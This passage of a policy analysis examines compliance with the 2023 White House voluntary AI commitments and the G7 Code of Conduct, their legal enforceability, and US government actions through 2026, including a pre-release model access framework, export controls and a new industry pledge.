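The administration set up even less oversight for the White House commitments. Companies promised to publish reports on their models, but nobody asked them to report on their compliance with all eight commitments, and no agency was responsible for checking it. Outsiders have had to assess compliance from public documents.

Wang and colleagues made the most thorough attempt to check compliance. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the text's own wording, and searched what each of the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024 for evidence. Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator. They agreed about three-quarters of the time, and the whole team resolved the disagreements.

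The average score was 53%. OpenAI came top with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, and Apple came last with 13%, although it had joined only five months before the cut-off. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69% and the September group 45%. The averages for individual commitments varied even more:

| Commitment | Average score | Details |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Red-teaming | 35% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed tests for every listed risk |
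| 2. Information sharing | 53% | All 16 had joined a forum; two shared non-public information with the government |
| 3. Security of model weights | 17% or 23% | At least ten companies scored zero |
| 4. Rewards for finding flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| 5. Watermarks and provenance data | 92% | Companies with no audio or image models got full marks |
| 6. Public reports | 64% | Every company reported capabilities |
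| 7. Research on societal risks | 55% | Only Google and Inflection showed that they empower their trust and safety teams |
| 8. Society's greatest challenges | 35% | No company scored for helping citizens understand AI |

Companies scored poorly on weight security in the study, which gives two different averages. The abstract reports 17%, with 11 companies at zero, while the detailed results report 23%, with ten at zero in the table of scores. Palantir accounts for the whole difference, since the table gives it 100% but the text lists it among the companies that scored zero.

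The 92% average for watermarking is inflated because half of the companies made no audio or image models and passed automatically. The eight that did averaged 84%, which is still the best result for any commitment. Many of these eight had adopted the same existing industry standard for provenance data, which may have made this commitment easier to keep.

A low score does not prove that a company broke its word. Apart from commitment 6, the companies never promised to publish evidence, and there are good reasons to keep some of it private. For example, a detailed description of a developer's defences against insider theft would help thieves. The scores of 17% and 23% for weight security therefore reflect disclosure at least as much as security. A score of zero is a reasonable cause for worry, but it does not show that a company's weights were unprotected.

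The scores can also be too generous. The researchers gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company also did something that undermined it. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it partners with child safety groups, although encryption on its platforms makes abuse harder to detect. A high score also does not show that the commitments changed what a company did, because it might have red-teamed its models without them.

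No official body judged whether companies kept the commitments, so each company was free to assess itself. Some had published accounts of how they complied, but the researchers did not always accept them. They gave Meta no credit for counting its public releases of information about its models as information sharing. They also gave Salesforce no credit for its bug bounty programme, because the company did not specify that the programme covered its AI systems.

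The signatories that later reported to the OECD mostly did well in the study. These seven averaged about 68%, while the nine that have not reported averaged about 41%. The group is small, and both figures partly reflect how willing a company is to publish. But the gap suggests that voluntary reporting mainly attracts companies that were already fairly open, and that the public learns least from it about companies that disclose little.

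### Could a regulator enforce a voluntary promise?

A voluntary promise can have legal consequences if a company makes it in public. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. Schildkraut and Millar argued that the White House commitments "potentially became enforceable" by the FTC once companies had announced them. They pointed out that the FTC had already penalised companies for breaking their own voluntary privacy policies.

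The comparison with privacy policies is sensible but has limits. A privacy policy usually tells customers something specific about their own data, such as that the company won't sell it. Some of the commitments are similarly concrete. A signatory that had neither set up a bounty scheme nor added its AI systems to an existing one would have plainly broken commitment 4. It would be much harder to show that a company had failed to "commit generally" to advancing privacy, or that consumers had relied on that promise when they chose a product. A company's lawyers could also cite the commitments' uncertain scope and the statement that companies only "intend" them to remain in effect until regulation arrives.

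The FTC has less basis for enforcing the Code, because a company that has never endorsed it has promised nothing. Inside Global Tech's *OECD Launches Voluntary Reporting Framework on AI Risk Management Practices* (2025) notes that the reporting framework, like the Code, has no basis in binding law. But a company that files a report has made detailed public statements about its practices and attested that they are accurate. If those statements were false, the FTC could in principle treat them like any other misleading claim, so the reporting framework may have made the Code a little more enforceable in the US than the G7 intended. This would not help with a report that was merely vague.

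### Are the texts too general to matter?

Schildkraut and Millar's main complaint about the Code was that it set out high-level principles with few concrete requirements. They read its statement that jurisdictions "may take their own unique approaches" as an admission that the G7 had no common view on how to regulate advanced AI. A company that followed the Code would still have to comply separately with each country's laws. Wang and colleagues similarly criticized the White House commitments, which do not specify how much red-teaming is enough or what counts as protecting children. They recommended that future commitments be specific, suit each company's role and require public evidence.

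CAIDP welcomed the reports to the OECD as a meaningful step, but told the G7 leaders in June 2025 that voluntary commitments would not give the legal clarity needed to protect human rights. It urged them to turn the principles into enforceable law.

Defenders of the general approach can reply that it is why so many different organisations take part. Bogen and colleagues partly agreed. A giant company that spans chips and cloud services could answer the same open questions as a three-person consultancy, and some organisations found that writing the report helped them to clarify responsibilities and find gaps in their own policies. According to the OECD's *The HAIP reporting framework*, University of Tokyo researchers interviewed 11 of the first 19 participants and found that companies were writing for several audiences at once, including international bodies and policymakers. Participants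 objected when the interviewers suggested ranking or scoring the reports.

Flexibility is a good reason to let a small company skip questions about training models that it does not train, but a much weaker reason to let a leading developer leave out its test results or avoid comparison with its competitors. Bogen and colleagues suggested that organisations state which parts of a report an independent auditor has checked, who did the work and what they found. That would give readers some reason to believe the answers, while leaving the Code voluntary and its wording as broad as it is now.

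## What has the US government done with both since January 2025?

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025. This ended the official policy of spreading the White House commitments abroad, but it did not cancel the commitments themselves, which predated the order by three months. His administration has since criticised international codes of conduct in general terms. In 2026 it made its own arrangements with AI companies, which give the government closer access to new models than the companies offered in 2023.

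### The companies' promises after the revocation

Companies made the White House commitments, so a president can only stop asking them to keep their promises, not withdraw the promises himself. What happens to the commitments has therefore depended mostly on the companies that signed them.

Anthropic is the best-known case of a signatory seeming to back away from the commitments. In March 2025 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, noticed that the company had removed them from its transparency hub, the section of its website on voluntary pledges. The missing text included promises to share information about AI risks and to research bias, according to *Anthropic Removes Biden AI Policy Commitments*, a TechCrunch story republished by All Global News. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, then said the company still intended to honour the commitments, according to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic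 Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025).

In the July 2026 version of the hub, Anthropic cites the Code under thirteen headings, from risk assessment to personal data. Its descriptions of its practices do not mention the 2023 White House commitments, although they cite a separate White House pledge on image-based sexual abuse. Anthropic is only one company, but the Code seems to have become more useful for it to cite, perhaps because the Code is not associated with an American president.

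### The AI Action Plan and the Code

The administration commented on codes of conduct in its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, archived by AGORA as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). The plan lists the UN, the OECD, the G7, the G20 and other bodies that have proposed AI frameworks. It says that too many of these efforts have favoured burdensome regulation, been influenced by Chinese companies, or produced vague "codes of conduct" whose cultural agendas conflict with American values.

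In a collection of expert reactions by Brookie, Herr and colleagues, Trisha Ray of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, called this "an apparent jibe at the G7 Code of Conduct". Her reading is plausible, since the G7 is on the list and the Code is probably the best-known document of its kind from any of these bodies. But the plan does not name the Code or the Hiroshima AI Process, and the complaint covers the work of at least six organisations.

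The administration also did not explain which cultural agendas it meant. Elsewhere in the plan, it told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI risk management framework. By that standard, the Code's language on diversity and disinformation would be objectionable, and so would the parts of the White House commitments in which companies promised to study bias and to build AI that helps with climate change. The plan is therefore better evidence that the administration is hostile to themes the two documents share than that it opposes the Code in particular.

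The administration agreed with much of both texts on security. It wanted federal agencies to evaluate leading models for cyber and weapons risks, and it proposed a new centre for sharing information about AI security threats.

It also did not propose leaving the international bodies. The State and Commerce departments were to use the US position in them to argue for approaches that promote innovation and "reflect American values". Trey Herr, in the same Atlantic Council collection, pointed out that the State Department had just closed the office responsible for countering China in technical standards forums. Trump has continued to take part in G7 talks on AI. A photograph in Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* shows him with the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind at a G7 meeting in Evian, France, on 17 June 2026. His attendance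 is weak evidence of support for the Code, but the administration's criticism evidently did not lead to a boycott.

The plan may have made the White House commitments harder to enforce. It called for a review of FTC investigations begun under Biden to ensure that they did not rest on theories of liability that "unduly burden AI innovation". It was already uncertain whether the FTC could treat a broken commitment as deception, and the commission now has less reason to test the question.

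### The June 2026 framework

The administration's approach changed after April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with advanced hacking abilities. On 2 June, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which gave federal agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework with AI developers.

A developer can ask the government whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, based on classified tests of the model's cyber capabilities. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The government and the developer choose those partners together, and the partners get the model early so they can make critical infrastructure more secure.

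Under the order, the 30 days end with the model's release to trusted partners, which may come well before the public can use it. Some accounts, including PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*, describe the period as ending with public release. A draft from May had allowed 90 days, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*.

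| | White House commitments, 2023 | Framework under the June 2026 order |
|---|---|---|
| What companies share | Information about risks and safeguards | Access to the model itself |
| With whom | Governments, other companies, researchers and the public | The US government, then selected partners |
| When | Public reports with significant releases; no fixed period for government review | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners |
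| Which risks | Weapons, cyber, bias and others | Cyber capabilities determine which models qualify |
| Who decides which models count | Companies, by applying the scope clause | The director of the NSA |
| Pressure to comply | Mainly publicity | Voluntary on paper, but export controls hit one developer ten days after the order |

The framework is much more demanding than the commitments but covers a much narrower subject. Commitment 2 did not oblige a company to let officials use an unreleased model. But a model that discriminated against job applicants or helped someone make a chemical weapon would not qualify for review under the framework on those grounds.

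PPC Land likened the framework to a mandatory requirement that Trump had revoked along with Biden's order. The comparison is only partly right, because Biden's requirement made developers of the largest models report on their training and safety tests but not hand over the models themselves. Trump's framework is formally optional but more intrusive for a company that takes part.

### Does the framework amount to licensing?

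On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The Brennan Center (2026) called the measure a ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, but everyone lost access, presumably because Anthropic could not check every user's nationality. A senior official blamed the controls on the company's "recklessness" in responding to concerns about the release (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that the models returned on 1 July.

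OpenAI then released GPT-5.6 on 26 June to only a small group of partners, at the government's request. The company objected that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default", as quoted in RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). It launched the model broadly after Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved the release.

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the steps together amount to a licensing regime, though no single one created it. The government now sets the standards, influences who gets a model early and affects when the public gets it. Conner wrote both this article and the one on open questions, so the two are not independent. But the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation had reached a similar view by 26 June. Its *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the order a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval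 regime".

The administration denies this. In section 3(c) of the order, Trump specified that the section does not authorise "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". A White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve private companies' releases (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). But in the same article, two people familiar with the matter said that the government had begun to dictate which organisations got early access, which Anthropic and OpenAI had previously decided themselves.

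The government's legal authority to license models is also disputed. An analysis in Just Security argued that licensing would require an existing statutory power or a new law from Congress, and that courts would block any attempt without one. Export controls are an existing power, but an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog argued that they fit this purpose poorly. One theory is that a foreign user might obtain controlled technology from a model's answers, though the Commerce Department's export office has said that potential access alone does not count. Commerce could instead have put the models on its control list, but the category that would have covered model weights came from a Biden-era rule that the department rescinded in May 2025.

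These objections suggest that the government may lack the authority to license models, but they do not show that it has not been doing so. Nor does the disclaimer in section 3(c), which applies only to the framework, because Commerce acted against Anthropic under other powers. A developer that has just watched a rival lose its best product for nearly three weeks will probably feel pressure to comply with an official request.

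Still, "licensing" is not quite the right word, since a licensing system normally has published criteria and a way to appeal. The administration finalised the framework in August but had not released it a month later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In October Conner still listed which models it covers as an open question. The 2023 commitments, by contrast, were public. The change from the July 2025 Action Plan is just as large, since the administration wrote there that whether and how to release a model was "fundamentally up to the developer".

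### A new voluntary pledge

On 29 September 2026 the White House again obtained voluntary commitments from AI companies, as it had in 2023. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed its four-point Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. All of them except xAI had also made the 2023 commitments.

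The companies promised internal controls, independent audits and oversight by their boards, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. The audits are the main advance on 2023, when companies agreed to let outsiders test their models but not to let anyone check their conduct. How much the public gains will depend on whether the companies publish the auditors' findings.

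Duball's headline quotes a description of the pledge as "morally binding", which is a fair way of admitting that it creates no new legal duty. The White House was considering whether to give the pledge legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomed the pledge as a path towards self-regulation but thought it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

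### Are the 2023 commitments still in effect?

A pledge by six companies about audits and controls does not cancel the broader 2023 commitments by 16. In the 2023 text, the White House wrote that companies intend the commitments to last "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". The text does not specify whose regulations count or how many of the eight subjects they must cover.

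On the most natural reading, the clause refers to US federal rules, since the companies made the promises to a US administration that was seeking legislation. Mondaq's *AI Leaders Commit to White House Supported Guidelines*, a legal note from 2023, read it that way and described the timing of federal rules as an open question. Congress had not passed a law on frontier AI by early December 2026, so on this reading the commitments continue.

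The June 2026 framework does not change that. The administration maintains that the framework is voluntary, which would mean it is not a regulation. Even if it amounts to licensing in practice, it covers little beyond cyber risk, which is only part of commitment 1.

California's SB 53 is a more serious candidate because it is binding and has been in force since January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, report on new models and tell the state about serious incidents. The frameworks must also cover the security of unreleased model weights, the subject of commitment 3. Anthropic has written a separate compliance framework for SB 53 and similar rules, and describes its older safety policy as voluntary. But SB 53 does not cover watermarks or the use of AI against disease and climate change, and it leaves out smaller developers. If a state law can trigger the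 clause, the commitments might have ended for OpenAI but not for Stability AI.

The EU AI Act matches more of the list. Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had duties on adversarial testing, incident reporting and cybersecurity, and the Act separately requires AI-made content to be marked. It has no real equivalent to the promises on bounties or society's greatest challenges, though "substantially the same" may not require a complete match. The larger difficulty is that the Act governs models on the European market. It would be strange for a promise to the US government to lapse because of an EU law, even if the wording does not exclude it.

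The clause also leaves open whether the commitments end together or one at a time. Ending them one at a time would be more practical, because a law on model security gives a company no reason to stop researching bias, but the text refers to the commitments as a group. Since the companies only "intend" the commitments to last, a signatory could probably leave without relying on the clause.
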